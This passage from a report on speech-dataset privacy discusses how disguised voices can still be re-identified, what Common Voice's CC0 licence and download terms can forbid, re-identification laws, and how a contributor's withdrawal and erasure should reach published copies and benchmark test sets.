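The software named the right person 33% of the time from original speech and between 18% and 29% of the time with four kinds of disguise, compared with 1.4% for guessing. It had been trained only on ordinary speech, so an attacker who trained it on disguised speech might do better. *VoxGuard* reports that gender and accent can be recovered almost perfectly from disguised recordings.

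Rahman and colleagues report even better results when they compare the guesses with the celebrities' true profiles, with up to 42% correct on disguised speech. That figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that the software guessed the age group correctly only 36% of the time for the same disguise, since a guess matches the true profile only if all four attributes are right.

The small pool also matters, because two genders, three age groups, 29 accents and six professions make 1,044 possible profiles, far more than the 72 people in the study. Nearly 39% of those people had a true profile that nobody else in the study shared. Among 100,000 people, an average profile would fit about 96. Such a profile would rarely identify Ana by itself, but it could narrow the pool before a voice matcher searches it, as the metadata did in the earlier calculation. A larger pool gives much less protection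 to someone with a rare combination of traits, such as an elderly speaker with an unusual accent.

### What the disguise costs the corpus

On clean audiobooks, the strongest disguises in the 2024 challenge raised the recogniser's WER from 1.85% to between 3.2% and 4.8%, which would be acceptable for many purposes. Recordings from ordinary life are harder to disguise well, as Zhang and colleagues found when they made seven altered versions of their YouTube speech. The table compares the original with three of the altered versions.

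| Version | Speakers linked correctly from 30 clips | Words that differ in an automatic transcript | Variety of voices (effective dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | – | 97 |
| New voices, with training to keep speakers distinct | 2.5% | 28% | 36 |
| Each voice a blend of eight other people's | 14% | 26% | 14 |
| Speech synthesised from text and pushed away from the original voice | 1% | 31% | 3 |

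The transcript column compares a recogniser's transcripts of the altered and original clips. Some of the differences are the recogniser's mistakes, but others are words that the alteration changed. Maintainers who published the altered audio with the original transcripts would therefore be training recognisers to write words that aren't in the recording. The last column roughly counts the independent ways in which the voices differ. A recogniser trained on less varied voices is likely to work less well on the public's speech.

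The linking figures probably understate the risk, because the matcher in this study was trained on ordinary speech and compared the altered clips with original recordings. It is closer to the naive attacker than to the one in the VoicePrivacy tests. When Dufour and colleagues used matchers trained on altered speech, five clips were enough to link most Common Voice contributors.

Voice disguise distorts the speech of people with strong accents or speech disorders the most, because the software has to recognise their words before it can reproduce them in another voice, and it makes more mistakes with speech that was rare in its training data. A disguise built on the audiobook-trained recogniser from the Speech Accessibility Project's experiment would replace many words spoken by people with Parkinson's disease with fluent but wrong ones. Even with every word correct, it might smooth out the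 slurred consonants and unusual pauses that a recogniser for these speakers needs to be trained on.

Nobody knows exactly how large this loss is. The VoicePrivacy tests use mostly clear, read English, with hardly any strongly accented speech and no disordered speech. Tomashenko and colleagues list this as a limitation of the challenge, but they also cite work in which disguised disordered speech stayed intelligible and useful for diagnosis. The systems they tested handle one speaker at a time, so they can't be applied directly to clips in which Ana and her brother talk over each other.

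Companies that diagnose illness from the voice are sceptical about altering recordings. Yuhan, Swain and colleagues (2026) interviewed representatives of eleven of them for *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*. One said, "I can't change the voice because… then it's not useful." The interviewers point out that these companies also have a commercial reason to keep their recordings to themselves, but the technical objection is sound. An altered voice that keeps the audible signs of illness also keeps something distinctive about the patient.

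For Ana's corpus, it would make sense to release a public sample with altered voices and make the original recordings available only through gated access. Altering every recording would make the corpus less useful, especially for speakers whose speech existing recognisers already handle poorly.

### "Not reasonably linkable by a listener"

Mozilla Data Collective, the platform that distributes Common Voice, says in its *Privacy Policy* (2025) that the recordings come without any personal data because the released clips are "not reasonably linkable by a listener to any individual or device".

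A stranger is unlikely to identify a speaker in a large corpus by ear, since few people would play thousands of hours of speech in the hope of recognising someone. People can compare voices by ear on a small scale, but not across a whole corpus. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) describes a small-scale test in which listeners sorted 16 clips into groups by speaker.

The statement is already weaker for a listener who knows the contributor. A friend who hears Ana's clip may recognise her within seconds, without comparing it with anything.

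An attacker can download, for free, the network that Wiepert and colleagues used to compute embeddings. Dufour and colleagues linked Common Voice clips to other clips by the same contributors in pools of up to 22,024 speakers, even after disguising the voices. Mozilla releases the original voices, along with any accent, age and gender that contributors chose to provide, so an attacker can use these details to narrow the pool without guessing them.

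Linking two Common Voice clips doesn't reveal the speaker's name. To find it, an attacker needs a named recording from elsewhere, which many contributors may never have published. Matching is also harder when the recordings were made on different microphones and in different years. Mozilla's phrase "not reasonably linkable" may therefore be accurate for many contributors today, but it isn't for a contributor with a podcast, and it could stop being accurate for anyone who later posts a video.

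The GDPR's test of reasonably likely means includes more than what a listener can hear, and free matching software is an obvious candidate. A contractual ban on identifying speakers may make honest downloaders less likely to use it. A particular downloader might still rely on *EDPS v SRB* to argue that the dataset isn't personal data for them, but that argument depends on who they are and what other recordings they can access, so it can't support a general statement that the dataset contains no personal data.

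A more accurate notice to contributors would read, "We publish your clips without your name, but someone who has another recording of you may be able to find them with free software."

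## What a licence can forbid and whom it binds

The dataset's maintainers can't stop someone who has a named recording of Ana from searching the published clips for her voice, but they can forbid it. They could put the ban in a copyright licence, in a contract that people accept when they download the clips, or in a data use agreement with an institution. A legislature could also ban it by statute.

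| Rule | How someone comes under it | Who enforces it | Does it bind someone who got the files from a stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright licence | By copying or adapting the recording, which needs permission | The rights holder | Yes, because they need permission too |
| Contract accepted at download | By clicking "I agree" | The other party to the contract | No |
| Data use agreement | An institution signs, usually for one project and certain staff | The maintainers, and the institution through its own discipline | No |
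| Statute | By doing what the law regulates, in a place where it applies | Regulators, prosecutors and sometimes the speaker | Yes |

A copyright licence applies to more people than a contract does, but copyright controls copying, so someone who plays a clip and recognises the speaker hasn't infringed it. A licensor can partly solve this by allowing people to copy the recordings only if they don't try to identify the speakers. This works only if copyright or a related right protects the recordings. *cc fact sheet* explains that data without such protection can't be licensed under copyright, although a contract about them may be enforceable.

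A data use agreement is legally just another contract. Its practical advantage is that a university or company signs it, so the maintainers know whom to contact, and the institution can discipline an employee who breaks the rules.

### Why CC0 needs a separate contract

Under Creative Commons' legal code for CC0, the rights holder gives up copyright and related rights "unconditionally" and for any purpose, and so keeps no rights that could be made conditional. Creative Commons' *CC0 FAQ* answers "Not really" to the question of whether people can control how others use a work after releasing it under CC0.

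The effect of CC0 also depends on who applies it. People who apply it surrender their own publicity and privacy rights in the work, as far as the law allows, but nobody else's. If the maintainers apply it to the corpus, Ana keeps hers. If she applies it to her own clips, a company that uses her voice in an advertisement could argue that she has given up the right to complain. The waiver wouldn't remove her rights under the GDPR, including her right to withdraw consent.

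Common Voice therefore imposed its ban through a contract. When the dataset was still available on Hugging Face, people had to share their contact details and agree "to not attempt to determine the identity of speakers" before opening the files. The English dataset of March 2026, with 99,724 speakers, has a similar condition. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists the licence as CC0 but also forbids identifying speakers or resharing the dataset.

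Creative Commons' *Modifying the CC licenses* accepts that the organisation can't prohibit separate agreements, but it doesn't allow the Creative Commons name or branding beside download terms that restrict what the licence permits. The policy also covers CC0. Mozilla's ban on sharing seems to conflict with it, although the contract can still be valid because the policy concerns trademarks. The CC0 label could also mislead someone who sees it on a copy and reasonably assumes that there are no further conditions.

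### What counts as identifying a speaker

In *Speaker IDs for Speaker Identification Model*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, developers asked whether the promise prevented them from training a speaker recogniser on Common Voice. They wanted to use the speaker numbers to teach a model which clips share a voice, then run the model on unrelated audio. They did not intend to match Common Voice speakers to recordings from elsewhere.

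The reply on behalf of Common Voice encouraged a broad reading, which would rule out matching and grouping a contributor's clips, but left the exact limits to the legal team. Practice has since been more permissive. The TidyLang 2026 Challenge's *Download Tidy-X Dataset* offers Common Voice recordings in 40 languages with speaker labels, and pairs of clips for testing whether software can tell if both have the same speaker. Participants get the recordings through Mozilla's own platform.

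The developers had the better argument on the wording. Learning that two clips come from speaker 417 doesn't determine who speaker 417 is. But it is unclear whether a ban on determining "identity" covers linking speaker 417 to speaker 88 in the corpus of health calls. The broad reading would cover this linking but would also forbid privacy tests like those by Dufour and colleagues on Common Voice.

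### Mozilla Data Collective's terms

The September 2025 terms for downloaders go well beyond the old promise (Mozilla Data Collective, 2025). Downloaders may not trace contributors, match their identity or try to "re-identify the individual contributor". Because the ban covers attempts, Mozilla wouldn't have to prove that anyone had found the right person.

The ban on mirroring is less certain. One clause forbids hosting a dataset elsewhere unless its licence expressly permits it. CC0 appears to permit it, since its purpose is to let people redistribute a work freely. But the Common Voice datasheet forbids mirroring, and so does an appendix to the terms, which has no such exception. Mozilla has the stronger case against someone who read all three documents, but it could have avoided the argument by removing the exception.

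Downloaders must also protect the data with "reasonable safeguards". In its *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025), the Mozilla Data Collective promises dataset owners encryption, access controls and activity logs on its own servers. It doesn't require downloaders to use any of these, so a researcher and Mozilla could disagree about whether a password on a laptop is enough.

If Mozilla closes someone's account, that person must delete their copies of datasets, "subject to the applicable End User License". This qualification may remove the duty for a dataset under CC0, because nobody can revoke the permission to keep a copy. The clause is more effective for datasets whose owners chose a licence that can end.

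The duties on model outputs suit speech synthesis better than speech recognition. Developers must ensure that outputs generated using a dataset contain no personal data, and must tell later users that a machine produced them. A voice clone of Ana would probably break the first rule. But if "outputs" includes everything produced by a model trained on the data, the rule would probably also forbid an accurate transcript of a stranger saying "my biopsy is on Tuesday, call me, it's Maria". Mozilla is very unlikely to have meant to forbid this, since it recommends Common Voice for training recognisers.

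No clause gives speakers the right to enforce the terms. Downloaders promise to compensate Mozilla for claims arising from their use of the data, but make no such promise to the people recorded. The terms specify California law, which lets an outsider enforce a contract only if, among other conditions, a motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit that outsider. Ana could argue that a ban on identifying contributors has hardly any other purpose. This would be a good argument, but a court would have to accept it before considering what the downloader did.

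Under the terms for providers, dataset owners must enforce their own licences. Mozilla may monitor downloaders but has no duty to do so. Owners also need Mozilla's written approval to upload anything that "could reasonably be used to create biometric identifiers". Read literally, this requirement covers every ordinary speech corpus on the platform. It is also hard to reconcile with Mozilla's privacy policy, which says the Common Voice clips contain no personal data.

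These terms name the Mozilla Foundation in San Francisco as the other party. Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced in May that the platform had become a separate British company. The foundation may transfer the contracts without asking downloaders, so the change needn't weaken the terms. But anyone enforcing them would have to show which organisation now holds the contracts.

### What the October 2025 move could not change

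Since October 2025, people have had to create an account on Mozilla Data Collective and accept its terms to download Common Voice, according to the Mozilla Foundation. *Release live*, a 2026 post on the project's forum, announced version 26.0, which is also on the platform. Mozilla therefore has a list of the accounts used for new downloads and a fuller contract with each account holder.

People who downloaded earlier versions made only the earlier promise, and Mozilla can't add duties to it afterwards. Many copies are still public. fsicoli's *common_voice_22_0*, a copy on Hugging Face with a CC0 label, was still listed in May 2026. mort666's *cv_corpus_v22* is a duplicate of that copy, made in December 2025, two months after the move. Another copy on Hugging Face repeats the promise not to identify speakers, but only because its uploader chose to include it.

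Owners normally use copyright to have such copies removed, but Mozilla can't easily do that because CC0 permits them. It could ask Hugging Face for help, or rely on its contract if the person who made the copy had accepted the new terms. Version 22.0 came out before the move, so fsicoli could have obtained it without accepting those terms.

The most useful change for Ana came in May 2026, when the platform introduced Request to Access, a function still in early testing that lets dataset owners see who wants a dataset and why before they allow a download. Her maintainers could refuse a request with no plausible purpose, which they can't do when everyone who clicks "I agree" gets the files.

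### Access rules with different aims

Bridge2AI-Voice, which the US National Institutes of Health funds, collects patients' voices to study whether they contain signs of disease. Its first release covered 12,523 recordings from 306 participants, but contained spectrograms and other measurements instead of the audio. Spectrograms are similar to the energy measurements that speech recognisers learn from. Researchers must register and sign an agreement to get these files, and need separate approval for the original audio.

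Publishing acoustic measurements instead of audio is meant to protect patients from re-identification and from disclosure of their health. It keeps a casual user from listening for a familiar voice, but it helps less against a skilled attacker. The networks that compute speaker embeddings usually learn from such measurements, and software can turn a detailed spectrogram back into intelligible speech. If the maintainers of Ana's dataset published measurements good enough for training ASR, someone could probably use them to match her voice as well.

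TalkBank, a collection of recorded conversations based at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps clinical banks such as AphasiaBank and DementiaBank behind passwords. Researchers and clinicians must apply for membership, and students need a supervisor. The recordings are often more revealing than Ana's, because some are videos. TalkBank relies on limiting access to professionals who could damage their careers by misusing the recordings. This is a reasonable way to protect patients while letting researchers see and hear what they need, but it excludes most independent developers.

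Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected recordings to build a speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language. It didn't want outside companies to take the data and sell the results back to the language's speakers. Under its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, Te Hiku acts as the data's guardian rather than its owner. It decides who may use the data and expects the benefits to return to Māori.

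The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which legal researchers at the University of Pretoria helped develop, also addresses unequal benefits. It gives more generous terms to users in African and other developing countries, while users in wealthier countries are expected to give something back. Mozilla Data Collective lists a collection of translated texts in Mada, a language of Cameroon, under this licence.

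A company could follow Bridge2AI-Voice's rules and still use the results in a way that Te Hiku would reject as exploitation. It could also pay a community generously under the Nwulite Obodo licence and then identify one of its members. Te Hiku's requirement to ask permission keeps some dangerous people out, but a maintainer who adopts a community licence mainly to prevent re-identification should add a clause that forbids it.

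### Laws against re-identification

Section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. Data count as de-identified if nobody can attribute them to a specific person "without more". Ana's clips, labelled with a speaker number, might meet this definition, but a clip in which she gives her full name would not.

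The offence applies even to people who never accepted any terms, and knowingly using the re-identified data can be a further offence. There are defences for preventing crime, for journalism and for people who reasonably believed the person concerned would have agreed. Researchers who test how well data have been de-identified also have a defence if they act in the public interest, intend no harm and report the result promptly, within 72 hours where feasible. Such a defence would protect research like that of Dufour and colleagues better than Common Voice's promise does.

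The penalty is a fine, not prison. In England and Wales, only the data protection regulator, or someone with the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, can prosecute. Ana could report the offence but couldn't normally prosecute it herself.

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business can treat information as de-identified only if it can't reasonably be linked to a particular person. The business must also take measures to keep it that way, publicly promise not to re-identify it, and bind recipients by contract to the same rules. A ban on re-identification is therefore required but not enough, and a company that published Ana's original voice would have difficulty meeting the first condition.

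The other rule covers patient information that has been de-identified under HIPAA. Businesses and other people may not re-identify it or try to, except for purposes such as treatment and certain research. Contracts to sell or license it must state this ban and forbid recipients from passing the data to anyone who hasn't accepted equally strict terms. A Californian clinic that licensed patients' speech could therefore be required to include the clauses that Mozilla adopted voluntarily. Regulators enforce these rules, and individuals can't sue under the Act for re-identification alone.

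### Four people with Ana's recordings

Suppose Ana's maintainers publish the corpus on Mozilla Data Collective under CC0 and the September 2025 terms.

A researcher at a British university might copy the corpus to a shared server and forget to set a password. Nobody may notice until a search engine lists the folder. The terms bind the university only if she had authority to accept them on its behalf; otherwise they probably bind her alone. Mozilla could close her account and claim for breach of the security duty, but it would struggle to show that it had lost money. The university has its own duties under the UK GDPR if the clips are personal data in its hands, so Ana could complain to the regulator or seek compensation from the university. A data use agreement would help most, because the university would have known about the project and could have checked the server beforehand.

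**A company with a business reason** sells fraud detection to banks. It compares the corpus with its recordings of bank customers to learn more about them, and finds Ana. The terms bind the company if an authorised employee accepted them. The company runs the comparison on its own computers, so probably only an employee would reveal it. Mozilla could seek a court order to stop the company, and an EU data protection authority could fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ana could claim compensation for the unlawful processing. The ban may work here even though a breach is hard to detect, because a company's lawyers are likely to read the terms and veto a project that plainly violates them.

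**A stalker** has an old voice message from Ana, wants to know where she lives now, and registers under a false name. The contract binds him in theory, but Mozilla would have to find him to enforce it, and he may have no money to pay damages. Ana is likely to notice only when he turns up in her street. He might argue that the GDPR doesn't cover a private search, though the household exemption would fit poorly with secretly tracking someone down. If he lives in the UK, section 171 could apply, as could the laws against stalking and harassment. All of these would be enforced only after he has found her, so the maintainers have a better chance of protecting her by checking who he is before giving him the recordings.

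Someone who got the files from a mirror has promised nothing to Mozilla or to Ana's maintainers, and he doesn't need a copyright licence because the recordings are under CC0. Mozilla could claim against the person who made the mirror, if that person had accepted the terms, but not against someone who only downloaded from it. If the downloader identifies Ana, only legislation can be used against him. She could rely on the GDPR if he works for an organisation or publishes what he finds, and a British prosecutor could rely on section 171.

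If the maintainers had kept their copyright and related rights instead of using CC0, they could at least object to his copying. They would still have to find out about him, and Ana would need to have given them the rights in her recordings.

### Whether a ban makes recordings less identifiable

Companies have another reason to like these bans. A company could argue that Ana's clips aren't personal data in its hands because the ban makes it less likely that anyone will use matching software on them.

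The argument draws on *Breyer* (C-582/14), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal websites storing their visitors' IP addresses. The websites didn't know who the visitors were, but their internet providers did. The court held that a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits identification or if it would take a disproportionate effort.

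It is doubtful whether a contract counts as a prohibition by law, and even a legal obstacle didn't settle the matter in *Breyer*. German law didn't let internet providers simply give a website's operator a visitor's name, but after a cyberattack the operator could ask the authorities to obtain it. The court looked at how identification might actually happen, and considered that route enough to make the visitors' IP addresses personal data if the operator could legally use it.

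*EDPS v SRB*, the 2025 ruling on coded comments, is more helpful to downloaders, but only if they cannot undo the coding or identify people by other means, such as comparing the data with other information. Identification by other means is hard to rule out with voices.

A contractual ban should still count when assessing the risk of re-identification. A hospital that has signed a data use agreement, keeps the recordings on a closed system and lets the maintainers inspect its logs is much less likely to identify Ana than a stranger who clicked to accept the terms. The ban and those controls together might make identification by the hospital unlikely enough, but the ban adds almost no protection against the stranger, who can easily break it unobserved.

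Even with the ban, the clips remain personal data for the maintainers while they hold the linking file. The court also held in *EDPS v SRB* that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the data are personal for the organisation that collects them. The maintainers must therefore tell Ana about the downloaders even if her clips are anonymous in the downloaders' hands. If a downloader starts matching her voice, it can no longer plausibly claim to have no reasonably likely means of identifying her.

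### Clauses worth having, in order

This ranking reflects how much each clause would protect a speaker like Ana. A community mainly worried about exploitation would instead put benefit-sharing near the top.

1. **Only named people whom the maintainers have approved may have the audio.** This rule takes effect before anyone has the recordings, and is the only one likely to stop the stalker. For sensitive speech, an institution should sign too.
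2. **Recipients may not pass the recordings on, whatever the licence permits.** The remaining clauses bind only those who accepted them, so each mirror creates users who have promised nothing.
3. **Recipients may not try to identify a speaker or compare the recordings with voices from outside the corpus.** Naming the comparison covers links between two unnamed recordings, which a ban on finding someone's "identity" may miss. Developers could still compare clips within the corpus, and the maintainers could approve privacy tests.
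4. **Speakers may enforce these bans themselves.** Ana suffers most of the harm from a breach, while the maintainers may have neither the money nor much reason to sue.
5. **Recipients may not make speech that sounds like a contributor.** Someone can copy Ana's voice without ever learning her name, so a ban on identifying her doesn't cover this.
6. **Recipients must report leaks, and any speaker they recognise by accident, within 72 hours.** The maintainers can't see what happens on other people's computers. A researcher who happens to recognise a cousin hasn't broken a ban on trying to identify speakers, but should keep it to herself and tell the maintainers.
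7. **Recipients must encrypt the recordings and delete them when the project ends.** Old copies on forgotten drives are a risk without any benefit to research. The contract should set an end date and avoid CC0, which lets people keep their copies forever. Deletion at a speaker's request needs its own clause.
8. **The maintainers reserve any copyright and database rights they hold.** This gives them a possible claim against people who use a mirror. It comes last because such rights may be weak or belong to someone else, and because the maintainers would first have to find the user.

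## Withdrawal and erasure from a dataset and its copies

Suppose Ana writes to the corpus's maintainers, "I don't want to be in your dataset any more." Her message could have any of four legal meanings, with different effects on the 216 clips they have published.

| What Ana does | When she can do it | What the maintainers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws consent (GDPR, Article 7(3)) | Whenever they rely on her consent; she needn't give a reason | Stop using her clips on the basis of that consent |
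| Requests erasure (Article 17) | When one of six grounds applies | Delete the data they hold about her, unless an exception applies |
| Objects (Article 21) | When they rely on a public task or legitimate interests, for reasons specific to her situation | Stop, unless they can show overriding grounds |
| Leaves a study | At any time, under the study's ethical rules | Stop recording her; those rules may let them keep earlier recordings |

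If publishing Ana's clips last year was lawful, it remains so after she withdraws her consent, but the maintainers can no longer rely on that consent to distribute them. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on research, they must also delete or anonymise the clips unless another legal basis justifies keeping them, and should confirm any deletion to her. Ana should still ask for erasure explicitly, because a maintainer could read "I withdraw" as a request to stop collecting new messages.

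Ana can't withdraw consent from a company that downloaded the corpus and relies on legitimate interests, because she never gave it consent. She can instead object on grounds relating to her personal situation. The EDPB's examples are a rare disease that could make someone identifiable in coded data and a family tie to one of the researchers. Ana might explain that anyone can now match her voice to her name because she has started a podcast. The company would then have to prove that its reasons for continuing outweigh hers. Researchers can refuse more easily if they need the data for a task in the public interest, and the EDPB extends this to private researchers whose interest coincides with the public's.

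Leaving a study is mainly a matter of research ethics. In studies covered by US federal rules, participants can stop at any time without penalty, but government guidance allows researchers to keep and analyse the data they have already collected. A European university whose legal basis for processing recordings is a public task, rather than consent, might also keep them after a participant leaves. The participant would have to object to the processing or show another ground for erasure.

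### When research is a reason to refuse

Ana can request erasure because she has withdrawn her consent and the maintainers have no other legal basis for processing her data. The GDPR lists five other grounds: the organisation no longer needs the data, the person has successfully objected, the processing was unlawful, the law requires deletion, or an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent. Her brother could argue that the processing was unlawful if the maintainers had published his voice without a legal basis.

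An organisation can refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research and statistics. For a speech corpus, research is the most likely reason. Article 17(3)(d) allows a refusal if deletion is likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB interprets this exception narrowly, and expects the organisation to show that it strictly needs the data and to consider each request individually.

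It also predicts that the number of people will matter. Ana's clips are about a thousandth of the corpus, and a recogniser needs many voices but not hers in particular, so the maintainers have no serious argument for refusing to erase them. If one of the 42 people with Parkinson's disease in the Speech Accessibility Project's experiment left the test group, the results would become slightly less precise, which is far from serious impairment. The exception could arguably apply to a corpus of eight people with a rare speech disorder, where one person may supply the only examples of severe symptoms. It could also arguably apply to a study that records the same people every year to follow how a disease changes their speech, at least until the study ends.

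The maintainers must also be doing research. The EDPB considers that running a research database with conditions on access can count as research, but that a corpus anyone may download for any purpose would have difficulty qualifying. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would have added a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the member states dropped it from an early compromise text.

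Even when the exception to the right to erasure removes the duty to delete a recording, storing it is still processing and needs a legal basis. A corpus that relies on consent loses that basis for a speaker's recordings when she withdraws. Maintainers of a very small corpus who expect to refuse deletions would do better to rely on a public task as their legal basis from the start, if national law provides one, and to tell speakers about the exception before recording them.

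Organisations don't always assess requests this carefully. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) reports on an inquiry in which 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure. More than a dozen authorities found difficulties with the exceptions, and some organisations applied them automatically. Posting a notice that reads "research dataset, no deletions" would be the same mistake. Only 764 of the 7,943 organisations the authorities contacted replied, and few of those worked mainly in research, so the inquiry can't show how common the mistake is among speech corpora.

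The United Kingdom has kept the same right and research exception. California's law lets people ask businesses to delete personal information collected from them, and its research exception applies only if the person gave informed consent. The law does not cover most universities and non-profit projects.

### Finding the clips to delete

To delete Ana's clips, the maintainers must know which ones are hers. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation whose purposes don't require it to identify people needn't keep extra information just to comply with the regulation. If the maintainers can show that they can't identify Ana, her right to erasure doesn't apply unless she supplies information that lets them find her data. If they destroy the linking file, she may therefore be unable to get her clips deleted.

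She could still send the original files or quote a few sentences, but a new voice sample is a worse solution because the maintainers would have to compare it with all 1,000 speakers. This would mean computing voice embeddings for people who may never have agreed to that. With the 0.1% false-match rate from the earlier example, they would also wrongly match about one of the other 999 speakers, and could delete that person's clips.

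A deletion code would avoid this. When Ana uploads her messages, the maintainers give her a long random code and store only its hash, from which nobody can practically work out the code, beside her speaker number. They can then delete her name and email address. If she later sends the code, they hash it again and find speaker 417. But if she loses the code, she may also lose her right to erasure, and without her email address the maintainers can't write to her about new uses or a data leak. For voice messages, which are so revealing, a well-protected linking file is probably better, because most people will lose a code within two years.

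Common Voice contributors could easily break the link between themselves and their recordings by accident. On its help page in June 2024, Mozilla advised people who wanted both their account and their recordings deleted to contact it before deleting their profile, because afterwards it would "have no way to link your voice recordings back to you". If they deleted only the account, their recordings would stay in the database in what Mozilla called anonymised form. People could also contribute without an account, which left less to connect them with their clips.

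The regulators found that some organisations treat closing an account as erasure, and that others replace deletion with weak anonymisation, such as swapping a name for a code. Mozilla did explain that deleting an account was separate from deleting recordings, but many people would naturally close the account first, which destroyed the link between them and their recordings. Asking users on the account-deletion page whether they also wanted to delete their recordings would have prevented this.

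Mozilla also warned that it might not be able to honour every request because of "data integrity issues". The GDPR has no exception under that name. To refuse a request, Mozilla would have to show that it couldn't identify the clips or that deleting them would seriously impair research. The research argument is hard to make for one contributor among tens of thousands.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *MCV (Common Voice)*, a registry entry last evaluated in March 2025 and based on the project's own information, says that Mozilla removes the username and email address when someone deletes an account. It also mentions a list of downloaders, kept to support the right to be forgotten. That list is hard to reconcile with Mozilla Data Collective's claim that the released clips contain no personal data, since such clips would contain nothing that anyone could ask to have erased. Common Voice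 has changed platforms since these rules appeared, so contributors should ask which rule applies now before they delete an account.

### How a deletion reaches other copies

Once the maintainers have deleted Ana's clips, Article 19 requires them to tell each recipient to whom they disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If she asks, they must also tell her who the recipients are. If they have made the data public, Article 17(2) requires them to take reasonable steps, considering cost and available technology, to inform others who are processing it that she wants their copies deleted.

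Neither article makes the maintainers responsible for deleting copies on other people's computers. Recipients must assess Ana's request under their own legal basis, and one might have a research exception that the maintainers lack. A recipient not covered by the GDPR may not have to delete its copy unless a contract requires it.

In *Proximus* (C-129/21), decided in 2022, a Belgian phone subscriber wanted his details, which several companies had shared, removed from directories. The EU's Court of Justice held that where several organisations rely on one consent, a person can withdraw it by contacting any of them, and that the directory's publisher had to inform the others. This could help speakers whose broad consent covers several research groups. It helps Ana less with companies that downloaded her clips and rely on legitimate interests.

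According to *7.4 Downloading data for publishing*, CLEAR Global, which runs the recording platform TWB Voice, requires people to register before downloading its public datasets and tracks the downloads. If a deletion affects a shared dataset, CLEAR Global tells the people who downloaded it. Contributors can also ask CLEAR Global for information on downloads of their data.

If a Hausa speaker asks to be removed from *TWB Voice 1.0* (2024), CLEAR Global can tell downloaders which recordings to delete without naming the speaker, because the dataset labels speakers with user IDs. The deletion must also cover recordings that reviewers rejected or haven't yet checked, which CLEAR Global publishes in separate parts of the dataset. Otherwise, a downloader who had kept only the approved recordings could delete those and think the job was finished while a colleague still had the rest.

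The download register lists the accounts that downloaded the files, but not the people who got copies from them. Sending a notice doesn't prove that anyone deleted the data. CLEAR Global could ask recipients to confirm deletion, then write again to those who didn't. That would be realistic for a small dataset, but much harder for one with tens of thousands of downloads.

Kyutai has even fewer options for handling a withdrawal, because its voice dataset is meant for open release. If nobody has to register, Kyutai can't write to each downloader. It can remove the clip and its published embedding from its own release and post a notice, but only people who come back to look will see it.

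A useful notice lists the withdrawn clips. File names are enough to identify them in an unaltered copy, but developers who merged several datasets may have renamed the files. The list could also include a hash of each sound file, which stays the same if only the name changes. The hash no longer matches if someone has cut the audio or converted it to another format, so developers should keep the original clip numbers when they merge datasets.

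Such a list can also draw attention to the clips Ana wants people to forget, because anyone with an old copy of the dataset could use it to look them up. The maintainers should send the list to registered downloaders instead of posting it publicly, leave out her reasons, and combine her clips with other speakers' withdrawals in a monthly list. They should remove the clips from their own site without waiting for the monthly list.

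The maintainers also need to publish a new version and withdraw the old one. Some hosts keep the history of every file, so a clip deleted from the current version stays available in earlier ones until the maintainers clear the history. They can keep the old version's page, without the audio, so that links in papers that cite it still work.

The Stack, a dataset of computer code, is a precedent for removal after release. *Consent by Design* describes how developers can check whether it contains their work and request its removal. The dataset's terms also require downloaders to move to newer versions as the maintainers remove material. Programmers can look themselves up by username, but a similar search page for voices would let anyone with a recording of Ana find her clips. A speech corpus should let her check only after logging in or entering her deletion code.

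### Deletion and fixed test sets

Researchers compare speech recognisers by running them on the same test recordings, sometimes for many years. If Ana's clips are in the test set, removing them can change the scores even though no recogniser has changed.

Suppose the test set has 15 speakers who each say the same number of words. A recogniser gets 10% of all the words wrong, but 20% of Ana's, because she speaks quickly. If *E* is the old word error rate, *w* Ana's share of the words and *e* the error rate on her speech, the rate without her is:

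*E*′ = (*E* − *w* × *e*) / (1 − *w*)

Here, the rate falls from 10% to about 9.3%. A researcher who compared a new model's score on the reduced set with an old score on the full set could mistake that difference for progress. Removing Ana from the training set would matter much less, since she is one of nearly a thousand speakers there. However, nobody could then repeat the original training run exactly.

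The EDPB accepts that researchers may need to keep personal data after a project so that others can reproduce the results. Researchers can use this to rebut a claim that they no longer need the data, but it doesn't automatically allow them to refuse to erase Ana's data after she has withdrawn her consent. At most, reproducibility would seem to justify keeping a locked copy for checking disputed results, if the maintainers had another legal basis for keeping it. It wouldn't justify leaving her clips on a public download page.

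A simpler solution for most comparisons is for researchers to publish the number of words spoken in each test clip and the number their system got wrong. If Ana leaves, anyone can remove her clips from those figures and recalculate every old score on the remaining speakers, without having her audio. This works only if researchers recorded the figures in time, so benchmark organisers should require them from the beginning. The organisers could also keep some speakers in reserve and replace Ana with someone of similar age and accent in the next version.

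Researchers could reasonably complain that even a small deletion creates work for everybody who uses the benchmark. A possible compromise is to set a deadline after which speakers can no longer leave the test set, but speakers often can't judge the danger by then. For *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors. They argue that contributing to early datasets such as LibriSpeech exposed people to new risks a decade later. The interviews show why someone might sensibly change her mind long after a deadline, though not how often ordinary contributors suffer harm, since professionals have more to lose from imitation than most volunteers. A deadline can encourage people to decide early, but it can't remove their right to withdraw consent under the GDPR.

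### Ana's request, step by step

Most organisations in the regulators' inquiry had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and seventeen authorities found missing or incomplete procedures. Ana's maintainers may therefore be handling their first request. They could do it like this:

1. Ana writes before closing her account. She withdraws her consent, asks for erasure of everything connected with her, and asks who has received her clips.
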